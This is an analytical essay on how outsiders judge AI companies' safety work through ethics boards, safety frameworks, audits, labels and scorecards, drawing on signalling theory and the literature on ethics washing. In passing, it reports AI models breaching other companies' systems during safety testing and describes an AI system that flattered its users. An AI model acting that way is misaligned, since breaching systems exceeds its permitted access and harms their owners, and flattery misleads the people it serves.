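# Ethics Boards, Safety Frameworks and Audits as Evidence of Safety Work in AI Companies

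## Why outsiders judge AI safety work by institutional markers

AI safety work is what an AI company does to keep its systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, mistakes, or the systems acting against their makers' intentions. It includes testing a model before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests, guarding it against theft, and sometimes deciding not to release it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are called frontier developers. They do most of their safety work in private.

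Customers, officials and journalists have to judge AI companies' safety work, and they mostly rely on institutional markers. These are visible features, such as an ethics board, a published safety policy or an outside audit, that outsiders take as evidence of good safety work. People have disputed how much trust these markers deserve since technology companies began to set up AI ethics boards in the 2010s.

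### Why the work is hard to see

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Frontier models are commercial secrets, and companies also have reasons to hide their tests, because later models may learn the answers to a published test during training, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons can contain some of that knowledge. In 2026 the US government drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models and kept its contents confidential, so an outsider who hears that a model went through the review cannot tell what it required. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter asking President Trump to release the framework, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared officials were quietly deciding who gets a head start.

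Failures would be a better guide to a company's safety than institutional markers if there were more of them. Car makers sell enough cars for their crash records to be informative. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, and the catastrophes its policies address are rare or unprecedented, so a careless company can keep a clean record for a long time. Lesser failures have become more common. In August 2026, Nolan reported, Meta became the third major laboratory, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. But outsiders can't rank the companies by these incidents, because a developer that watched its models less closely might have had nothing to disclose. Warnings inside a company are even harder to observe. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,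 relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that these concerns went unheeded. The newspaper relied partly on company emails, and its report appeared after the breach.

Experts also disagree about what good work looks like. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests, the field "remains poorly defined and inconsistently measured". Across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model.

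Sociologists would expect people to rely on institutional markers when they can't readily judge an organisation's work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) contrasted firms whose output buyers can easily judge with schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units, whose output is hard to judge. Buyers who can judge a product gain the right to inspect it, and efficiency often decides which firms succeed. Where nobody can readily judge the output, people inside and outside the organisation ask for recognised rules and structures that give them confidence, and the organisation gains legitimacy by adopting them. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies then accept credentials at face value, which is more stable for everyone than inspection. A safety team at a frontier AI developer fits this description closely because its main product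 is the absence of harm.

### The markers and their readers

Six kinds of marker do most of the work in judgements about AI companies.

| Marker | What it is | What outsiders tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Board | A body that advises on a company's decisions or has power to block them | Somebody can say no |
| Safety framework | A company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models | The company has decided in advance when to stop |
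| External review | An assessment by people outside the company; an audit if it checks conduct or claims against a stated standard | Somebody independent has looked |
| Certificate | A certifying body's statement that a company or its procedures meet a standard | The procedures reach a known level |
| Publication | A safety paper at a respected venue, or staff with a record of such papers | The company has real expertise |
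| Scorecard | Grades that an outside organisation gives to several companies, largely from public documents | A better grade means safer models |

Customers such as banks and hospitals use institutional markers because they can seldom test a model thoroughly and want something to show their own boards if things go wrong. Recruits use the markers too, which sometimes harms the cause they mean to serve. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, drew comments about people who had misjudged their own contribution to AI safety. Scholl replied that people often believe that work on making AI more capable helps safety merely because a company's leaders pay lip service to safety.

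Investors want to know how a company manages its risks. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball noted. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, observes that legislation now uses such policies as a point of reference, so regulators can judge a company partly by what it has written about itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology when he explained new audits and controls in September 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

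### From principles to audits

The early markers were boards and statements of values. When Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2018 Google posted seven AI principles, the first of them "Be Socially Beneficial". Microsoft published a book calling for a human-centred approach, and the German software company SAP appointed an ethics panel that included a theologian. In *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, Obradovich, Powers and colleagues listed these initiatives and granted that it was natural to applaud them, but worried that some of the publicity created "the surface illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality". In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and dissolved it about a week later, which gave such critics another example.

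Official ethics bodies met the same suspicion. In April 2019 the European Commission presented ethics guidelines from a group of 52 experts. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticised the guidelines in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. Together, these judgements describe the AI ethics documents of the time fairly well, since even the best were vague.

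Later promises were more specific. In 2023 companies gave the White House voluntary commitments that included internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records their intention to keep these commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues arrived. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed commitments under which developers would publish safety frameworks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord that promised independent audits, with auditors to be in place by December 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies had first declared values, then described procedures, and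 then promised outside checks. This makes their conduct easier to compare with their promises, although all three sets of commitments were voluntary.

### Self-regulation, decoupling and the kinds of washing

Self-regulation means rules that companies or an industry set and enforce for themselves. The term is neutral, since an industry may police itself well or badly. It is also much older than AI. Stock exchanges and professional associations governed their members this way long before anyone applied the idea to software. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that "ethics" had become the new name for self-regulation in technology policy.

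Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its daily practice. The idea in this form comes from Meyer and Rowan. They argued that when the structures an organisation must display conflict with its practical work, it keeps the two separate and avoids inspections that would reveal the gap. Goals become vague and data on results disappear from view. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. None of this requires bad faith. Staff may believe in the official structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and Meyer and Rowan considered the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent".

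To accuse a company of ethics washing is to say that it uses ethical language or bodies to gain trust without changing its conduct. The term is modeled on "greenwashing," which Seele and Schultz (2022), in *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing*, trace to the biologist Jay Westerveld. In 1986 he applied it to hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake and so cut their own laundry bills. Wagner credits "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018.

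Early users of the term "ethics washing" meant that companies were using ethics to avoid legal regulation. Wagner described a member of DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company acted, while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reported a similar view from Metzinger, that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent legislation. The term has since taken on a broader meaning. In *Expert Comment*, Harcourt uses it for seeming to take a worry about AI seriously and then dismissing it with "a meaningless kitemark" (a kitemark is a British quality label).

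"Machinewashing", a word Obradovich and colleagues proposed in the Boston Globe, has nearly the same meaning. Seele and Schultz attribute the word to Wagner, but Wagner's chapter uses only "ethics-washing". Seele and Schultz define machinewashing to include misleading actions as well as misleading statements about ethical AI, along with covert lobbying against stricter rules.

Safetywashing means presenting work or a company as making AI safer when it contributes little or nothing to safety. Scholl proposed the word in July 2022, and gave the example of a new company that wanted to train models to operate every available software interface and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". One commenter remembered hearing the word often in AI ethics circles in 2018, so Scholl may have reinvented it. The 2024 benchmark analysis of the same name uses it more narrowly, for misrepresenting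 gains in capability as gains in safety. A company could avoid that and still safetywash in the broader sense, for instance by publicising a safety team that has no influence over releases.

### Existence, process and outcome

People arguing about washing often confuse three questions: whether the marker exists, whether the process behind it works, and whether it makes the models safer. Suppose a company announces that outside experts tested its new model. Anyone can confirm the announcement, and probably the experts' names. Whether the process worked depends on things like how much time and access the experts had and whether a bad result could have delayed the release, which are harder to establish. Even a thorough test may not have made the released model less harmful, since the testers may have looked for the wrong danger, or the company may have had no remedy for what they found.

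A developer may do careful work without an ethics board, or release a dangerous model despite having a conscientious one. Tim Fist, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, said of security in July 2023 that there is "a big difference between doing something on paper" and doing it well enough to reduce the main risks (CNAS 2023).

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the literature on decoupling in organisations, distinguishes two gaps. In a gap between policy and practice, the organisation does not do what its policy lays down. In a gap between means and ends, it follows the policy, but the activity fails to serve its purpose. The review argues that the second gap has become more common and consequential. Under pressure for accountability, organisations build ever more elaborate structures to monitor activities whose effects remain obscure, and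 often divert resources from their core goals. If that holds for AI companies, they could add boards, reports and reviews, and every employee could follow the rules, without any improvement in the models.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) makes a similar distinction for one marker, the safety framework. It grades a framework separately on effectiveness (whether the commitments would contain the risk), adherence (whether the company will keep them) and assurance (whether third parties can vouch for either). Assurance deserves its own category because a process may work well without outsiders being able to tell.

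The discussion under Scholl's essay shows how easily a safety document can exist without the process it is meant to reflect. The researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire on which authors explain how their paper reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Another commenter compared it to the safety forms in undergraduate psychology courses, which most students filled in shortly before the deadline to fit the study they had already planned. The commenter also thought that almost any AI paper could claim some benefit at a high enough level of abstraction. A colleague of Hendrycks conceded that people would exploit the form, but preferred a specific written claim, which critics can attack, to vague assurances that change with the audience. Both had a point, because a completed sheet is poor evidence that a paper reduces risk, but it does make a false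 claim easier to challenge.

### Whether anyone can show washing without an agreed standard

The most common objection to the charge of washing is that nobody agrees on what adequate safety work is. Accusing a company of washing means claiming that its safety work looks better than it is, which seems to require some way to measure the work itself. The objection is a serious one, because if many safety benchmarks largely track capability, critics can't measure safety any better than the companies can. Specialists can also disagree in good faith over whether training today's models to refuse dangerous requests helps keep far more capable models under control, so work that one calls safetywashing may seem a reasonable bet to another. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) also warns that critics who condemn corporate ethics can come to treat ethics itself as nothing more than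 boards and self-governance schemes.

But the objection bears mainly on outcomes. A company that promised to test its models before release either did so or did not, and an observer with the right documents can settle the matter without any theory of adequate safety. The same goes for much of the process. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a serious ethical approach:

- early and regular involvement of outside stakeholders;
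- independent external oversight, which need not be public;
- transparent procedures that explain why the organisation took a decision;
- a stable list of standards, with reasons for choosing them over others;
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental or human rights;
- a clear statement of how the commitments relate to existing law, including what happens when they conflict.

A critic can apply all six criteria without knowing which technical methods make a model safe. Wagner judged that DeepMind and the European Commission had both failed to address many of them.

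The disagreement is only partial. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found shared features in developers' frameworks. These include tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities, and conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards fall short. Companies that have written such a condition into their policies cannot easily claim that nobody knows whether it belongs there, though they may disagree about the threshold.

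Critics can also allege decoupling without showing that a company intended to mislead. Most definitions of washing include that intention, which outsiders can seldom prove. A customer or regulator who has relied on an empty policy is no better off because the people who wrote it were sincere.

Without a standard for adequate safety work, companies also cannot use a board, a certificate or a favourable review to establish that their own work is adequate. An auditor can confirm little more than that a company followed its own policy.

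## When a signal tells careful developers from careless ones

An outsider who can't judge a developer's safety work can still ask which companies would have gone to the trouble of getting a marker such as an audit. If an audit is easy for a company that already tests its models well and hard for one that doesn't, having had one is evidence of good testing, even to someone who couldn't follow the auditor's report. Economists call a marker used this way a signal, and their models show when an observer should believe one and how easily it can stop being informative.

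### The separating condition

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. If "enough" is 1.5 units, it costs the more productive workers 0.75, which is less than the 1 they gain in pay. It would cost the less productive workers 1.5, so they don't get it. Employers therefore sort the applicants correctly, even though education in the model doesn't make anyone more productive.

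The same reasoning carries over to AI. Call b the gain to a developer when outsiders believe it is careful, whether in extra customers, easier recruitment or lighter regulation. A marker separates careful developers from careless ones when

cost to a careful developer ≤ b < cost to a careless developer.

Suppose an audit costs a careful developer $20 million, mostly in staff time, and a careless one $80 million, because the careless one must first build the tests it skipped and delay a release. If b, the benefit of having the audit, is $50 million, only the careful developer pays for it, so the audit is a separating signal. If b rises to $100 million, perhaps because a stock-market listing is near, the careless developer pays too. It then has to build the missing tests, but no one can use the audit to tell the two companies apart. If b is only $10 million, neither pays. An audit can therefore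 lose its value as a signal even if the auditors' work doesn't change.

In this model, a signal is trustworthy when it is harder or more expensive for careless developers to send than for careful ones, although people tend to assume that any expensive signal is trustworthy. A $30 million gift to university safety research costs both developers $30 million, so either both make it or neither does. A careful developer can easily publish last year's complete test records, whereas a careless one has no records or embarrassing ones. Fines for false statements also help separate the two, because they make the signal more expensive for careless developers. A giant company may easily afford a signal that a small, careful laboratory can't, in which case the signal mostly separates large developers from small ones.

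### Talk, disclosure and silence

A company can say that safety is its highest priority just as easily when this is false as when it is true, and nobody can check. Game theorists call this cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still convey some information when the speaker and listener want nearly the same thing. In the textbook version of their model, the truth is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were a little higher. If the speaker wants to exaggerate by 0.1, it can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.3. If it wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the listener should ignore everything it says.

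If a developer wants as much trust as it can get, whatever the truth, its general assurances to customers should carry no weight. But a rival might reasonably believe the same developer's warning about a gang of thieves attacking them both, because the developer has little to gain by exaggerating.

When outsiders can check a developer's claims, they can also learn from its silence. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed sellers who can withhold information about quality but cannot lie about it. If five developers' models score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a reliable safety test and none publishes its score, customers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. Customers then expect the silent ones to average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes, followed by the one with 30. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and customers can infer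 that its model is the worst.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and colleagues urged AI companies to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test against evidence. They proposed methods for supplying that evidence, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, shared records of incidents and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. With these methods, a company's statement about how much computing power went into a model can be tested, provided somebody independent can check the measurement. None of them can verify a promise to act in society's interest, which a careless company can make as easily as a careful one.

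Inferring a bad result from a developer's silence depends on conditions that AI companies often don't meet. Customers have to know that the developer has a result, but it may never have run the test. Publication also has to be easy and safe, which is hardly true of a detailed test for knowledge of biological weapons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside verification of developers' safety claims, argues that transparency alone cannot produce well-calibrated trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It recommends giving auditors secure access to what the public can't see. Auditors could then check the developers' claims, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

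Customers also have to be suspicious of products that carry no label, and experiments suggest that they are not suspicious enough. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness and some with no label. Participants rated the unlabelled products about the same as those with the intermediate label, even though they had seen the red labels and so knew that a product could do badly. Pfeuffer points out that where certification is optional, people may assume that nobody has assessed an unlabelled product yet.

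Other evidence shows that developers do lose some trust by staying silent. In the last of three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, people who had encountered an AI system with a certification label trusted an unlabelled system less and were less inclined to use it. The two findings are compatible, since trust in an unlabelled product may fall when labelled rivals appear but still remain near the middle of the scale. That moderate trust gives a developer with a poor test result a strong reason not to disclose it.

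Critics could push companies to disclose more by exposing those that publish only their good results. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell's *Greenwash* (2011) models this approach with a firm that may know that some of its activities turned out well for the environment and others badly. The firm can report everything, only its successes, or nothing, and an activist group may investigate and punish it for hiding failures. This threat leads some firms to report everything. Under certain conditions, others stop reporting even their successes, because outsiders can't be sure that a silent firm knows anything worth hiding. Attacks on selective reporting can therefore leave the public with less information.

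Similarly, an AI developer that expects critics to comb a long system card (the document reporting a model's tests and limits) for omissions may issue a short one. Lyon and Maxwell found a case for policies that encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, which make a firm more likely to know its own environmental record. Requiring AI developers to run certain tests would have a similar effect, because a company known to have run a test could no longer claim that it was silent because it didn't know the results.

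### How far a marker should move an observer

Few real markers perfectly separate careful developers from careless ones, because some careless developers obtain them and some careful ones don't. An observer therefore needs to know the likelihood ratio, which is the share of careful developers that show the marker divided by the share of careless developers that do.

Suppose that 30 of 100 developers are careful and 70 are careless, and that 90% of the careful ones and 70% of the careless ones have an ethics board. Then 27 careful and 49 careless developers have boards, so a developer with a board has about a 36% chance (27 in 76) of being careful. That is only slightly above the 30% chance for any developer, so an observer learns very little from seeing a board. If only 10% of the careless developers had boards, the chance would be about 79% (27 in 34). The table adds two more cases and shows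 what a missing marker implies.

| Careful developers with the marker | Careless developers with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of care if present | Chance of care if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% | no such developer |

When a marker is common, its absence can be stronger evidence than its presence. Having the board in the top row raises the estimate by only six points, but lacking it lowers the estimate by seventeen. Outsiders therefore have good reason to worry if a frontier developer has no published safety framework, but a published framework should reassure them only a little.

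When every developer adopts a marker, as in the bottom row, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applies signalling theory to the AI industry, recommends asking what a token has come to mean through a community's use of it, as well as what it literally means. By that test, a safety framework meant more when two or three companies had one than it did after sixteen had promised at Seoul to publish one. Once the law requires a marker, an observer can no longer learn anything about a particular company from its compliance, though the law may still be a good one because it can make careless companies behave better.

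The contents of the companies' frameworks and audits can still distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The third row could describe a published account of a failed test that led the company to postpone a release. Most careful developers might never have occasion to publish such an account, so its absence would prove little. But careless developers would hardly ever publish one, so its presence would be nearly as informative as the far more common marker in the second row.

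Adding up markers is also risky, because they may not be independent. Three independent markers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise the 30% estimate to about 92%. But suppose they are a company's safety framework, a good grade from an organisation that read the framework, and a newspaper article reporting the grade. The grade and the article would have appeared for any company with the same document, so they add almost nothing, and the right estimate is about 56%. An audit based on the auditor's own tests would provide much more independent evidence than one based on the company's documents.

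### Four ways to make a signal costly

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote for policymakers who have to judge the intentions of governments and companies. They defined costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down, and described four kinds.

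Political scientists use the same four kinds of signal to study threats between states. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) derived them by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Quek asked 1,707 American adults to imagine that one country had threatened another with war, and to say how likely the first country was to carry out the threat. Each participant read about one kind of signal, at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. The table combines the CSET report's examples for AI with the average credibility scores from Quek's experiments.

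| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI | Credibility from 0 to 6 at no, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | Large investments in testing facilities | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
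| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover them by following through | Investment in more interpretable models | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

The descriptions differed in wording even when the cost was zero, so the scores are best compared within a row. In three of the rows, a low-cost signal was no more credible than one with no cost. Only reducible costs improved credibility at both the low and high levels. American adults judging imaginary countries are very different from a bank choosing an AI supplier, but it seems plausible that a safety promise deserves about as much belief when breaking it would bring a company one day of bad press as when breaking it would have no consequences.

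A safety framework constrains a company only if outsiders can detect a breach and the company can't quietly rewrite the policy before a release. Careful and careless developers alike give up the money they spend on a testing facility. Under the separating condition, that spending is informative only if careful developers pay less for the facility or gain more from a good reputation, perhaps because they expect to need it for longer.

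The CSET report treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude as a case of installment costs. Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, giving up an early lead that it could not win back. That looks costly, but an outsider can't tell deliberate delay from ordinary lateness unless the company can show that the model was ready. Quek adds that a sender may stop paying installments, so a signal of this kind sometimes needs a binding promise to back it. The same applies to any developer that announces a multi-year budget for safety research.

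Reducible costs come closest to meeting Spence's condition. A company that invests in making its models easier to interpret spends the money up front, but recovers some of it if it uses the tools to find faults before its customers do. A company that makes the same investment only for publicity never recovers the money. The signal therefore costs the careful developer less, even though both companies initially spent the same amount.

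### What the public gives in return for a label

The separating condition also depends on b, which nobody has measured for a frontier developer. Related studies have tested whether labels and certificates make ordinary people trust AI more, and their results conflict.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 Swiss adults to rate their trust in AI systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and music recommendations, and their willingness to use them. Participants then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a real label based on an audit against 35 criteria, and rated the same systems again as if they had earned it. On a scale of 0 to 100, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the systems also rose. But the survey had no control group, and people who answer the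 same question before and after learning about a label can easily guess which answer the researchers want. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. In the researchers' separate interviews, some people worried that a label without measures of accuracy could produce "blind trust".

A study with separate groups found that stated quality checks had almost no effect on trust or investment. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to a financial adviser. Each group was offered a human adviser or one of three AI systems: one with no stated quality checks, one certified by the well-known German testing body TÜV, or one with a mathematical proof of correct functioning. Average trust was 3.16 out of 5 for the AI with no stated checks,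 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the one with a proof. The sums invested rose slightly, from about €52,000 to €54,000 and €56,000, but the differences were well within chance. The proof did make people feel that they understood the system better. Learning later whether their investment had gained or lost money changed participants' trust substantially.

The wording may be part of the explanation. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a caveat few companies would print beside a seal. Labels may also help only some systems. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labelling, noted the same conflict in earlier research and cited a suggestion that labels work best for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. The lack of a control group can't fully explain the conflict, because de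 Almeida and colleagues compared separate groups and found that even a simple label increased trust. Their first experiment had 128 participants, recruited largely through social media.

Warning labels seem to have modest effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used an AI system that flattered them. Warnings about the flattery or its effects slightly reduced people's trust in the system and their wish to return to it, but had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

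Consumers probably give a company a small reward for a label, and may do so without asking what the label means. Pfeuffer told participants that the colours reflected seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but gave no thresholds and assigned the grades at random. A green grade still earned more trust than a red one, and people said they would pay more for a better grade, but their opinion of the brand did not change with the grade. When the reward b is small, costly markers are a poor investment even for careful developers. If the public also rewards all green labels equally, a careless company will look for the cheapest one, which is how adverse selection in certificates begins. Banks, investors and recruits may well be more discerning than the people in these experiments, and they matter more to a frontier developer.

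### The reward of lighter regulation

Regulators can reward companies much more than consumers can. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety techniques to steer governments away from binding rules and towards voluntary standards. Their main example is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Company safety frameworks present evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Yet when California considered a bill on frontier models in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government the year before. In Yew and Judge's account, the two claims support each other, because the tests' rigor justifies self-regulation while their immaturity justifies more research in place of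 law.

Amodei's position is consistent. A company can sensibly base its own decisions on an imperfect test that would be unwise to write into law, because the company can replace the test next month. But anyone who accepts that the science is too immature for law should also give less weight to a safety framework that depends on it. Yew and Judge do not say that the techniques fail to protect people, and they describe what companies stand to gain more fully than they show the effect of the lobbying. For instance, Google asked the European Union in 2021 to keep open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts such software with some exceptions, but that doesn't show that Google's request was the reason.

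Officials sometimes take a technique at face value. Yew and Judge cite a document from the European Parliament's archive unit that says Constitutional AI "ensures" that the system follows its rules. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles using feedback from AI. No training method ensures that a system follows its rules, and a regulator who believes the claim has less reason to check.

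If Yew and Judge are right, developers share part of the reward for looking careful, because preventing a law spares even those that did nothing to prevent it. Careful companies would then have a motive to help careless ones produce respectable-looking frameworks, since one obvious laggard could bring on legislation for everybody. Industry-wide commitments with modest requirements serve that purpose well, but they also bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, because careless companies can meet them too.

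### Sincere companies that are wrong

In signalling models, the sender usually knows its own type. An AI developer may not know whether its AI model is safe, because it can test thoroughly for the wrong danger. All its signals may then be honest, and observers may correctly conclude that the company is careful, but they would be mistaken to infer from this that the AI model is safe.

A marker can be strong evidence that a developer is careful but weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of careful developers have adequate safeguards and, partly by luck, so do 40% of careless ones. A marker that raises the probability that a developer is careful from 30% to 79% then raises the probability that its safeguards are adequate only from 46% to 56%. Better markers would help little, because the limit comes from how little anyone knows about making advanced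 AI safe. The marker becomes more valuable as that knowledge improves.

In the models, a company is also a single decision-maker whose carefulness never changes. In practice, a safety team may be careful while the executives who decide on releases are not, and a signal the team produces is mainly evidence about the team. A developer that could take its time when it had no rivals may also hurry once it has some, and an audit from two years earlier describes the company as it was then.

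Likelihood ratios are also hard to estimate. To find out what share of careless developers have an ethics board, an observer would first have to identify the careless developers, which is what the signal was supposed to help with. There are too few frontier developers, and too few known disasters, to estimate the share from experience. An observer can make a rough judgement by asking what a careless company would have to do to produce the same signal, and what it would lose if somebody found out it was careless. For an ethics board, the answer depends on who appoints the members, what they are allowed to see and whether they can stop a release.

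## Ethics boards and other oversight bodies

AI companies have set up several kinds of body to oversee their own conduct. An advisory board of outside experts gives opinions that the company may ignore. A board of directors has legal authority over the company and can dismiss its chief executive. At Anthropic, a separate trust chooses most of the directors. Internal ethics and safety teams are made up of employees, whose managers can reassign them. A company announcement can make any of these bodies sound able to stop a release, so an outsider has to look at how the body works.

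*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices a company makes when it creates such a board: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. An outsider can learn most from who appoints and dismisses the members, what they may see, whether the company must follow their decisions, whether they can publish, and who pays them.

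### How a board gets the power to refuse

A company that picks a board's members can pick agreeable ones, and if it can also dismiss them, the rest will be careful not to oppose it. Schuett and colleagues favour having a separate committee choose the first members and the board choose their successors. They would allow removals only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never because of a member's position on a substantive decision. A board of employees can't have this protection, since senior management can disband it at any time.

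Members also need to know what the company is doing, but an outside board relies on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company might hold back a document, deliver it late or bury the important part in a very long one. They suggest that members build relationships with a few trusted employees and check management's reports against other sources, such as internal auditors. That takes time, and none of the outside boards they looked at seemed to require full-time work. The board at Axon, an American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings a year.

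A company can make a board's decisions binding by setting the board up as a separate legal entity and signing a contract with it. The board still can't force the company to obey, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. A board without a contract can still pressure the company to follow its advice by publishing the advice or resigning, particularly if employees also threaten to leave. The right to publish is therefore a large part of an advisory board's power.

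Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, has the most elaborate protections. Meta pays several years' funding in advance into a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, the board had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year, and members reportedly earned six-figure sums for part-time work. It was also the only ethics board they knew of that could make binding decisions. But a wrong ruling on a post costs Meta very little, whereas a board that blocked a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars. Meta's acceptance of binding rulings on posts is therefore weak evidence that any company would let a board block a model.

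A board with a veto would be a good signal in the economists' sense, because a careless developer would expect it to block more of its releases than a careful developer would. An advisory board is a weaker signal because it burdens both about equally. Schuett and colleagues expected that many companies would oppose a binding board because it would take power away from them.

A 2025 test offers another way to recognise a merely symbolic ethics office. It is based on a theory of power inside organisations that Hickson, Hinings and colleagues published in 1971. According to the theory, a department has power if it deals with uncertainties that matter to the organisation, if nobody else could easily do its job, and if it is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and the organisation would soon run into trouble without it. Under the test, an ethics office without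 such power is symbolic, even if its staff are sincere. An investigator would ask which projects need the office's approval, whether it has ever refused one, and whether other departments obey it.

An office can pass this test at a company that is still ethics washing. The office may be too small to watch the whole company, the company may skip its reviews when a deadline is close, or the office may use its power to hide misconduct. The centrality requirement also suits a safety team less well than a payroll department, because a team that prevents one disaster in ten years could close without anyone noticing for most of that time. The questions about approvals and refusals are more useful because they concern events that leave records.

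The best-known bodies differ widely in who chose their members, what they could do and how much they revealed.

| Body | Who chose the members | What it could do | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, after 2014 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Reports that it existed |
| Google's external council, 2019 | Google | Advise | Members' names; a planned summary of discussions |
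| Axon's ethics board, 2018–2022 | Axon's directors | Advise | Two annual reports and a public resignation |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A formation committee, then the board itself | Overrule Meta on particular posts | Its rulings |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, under its 2025 terms | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Halt a model's release | The agreement that defines its powers |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2026 | The founders had a part in choosing the first trustees; trustees choose their successors | Elect and remove most directors; approve some risk reports | The trust agreement, filed in October 2026 |

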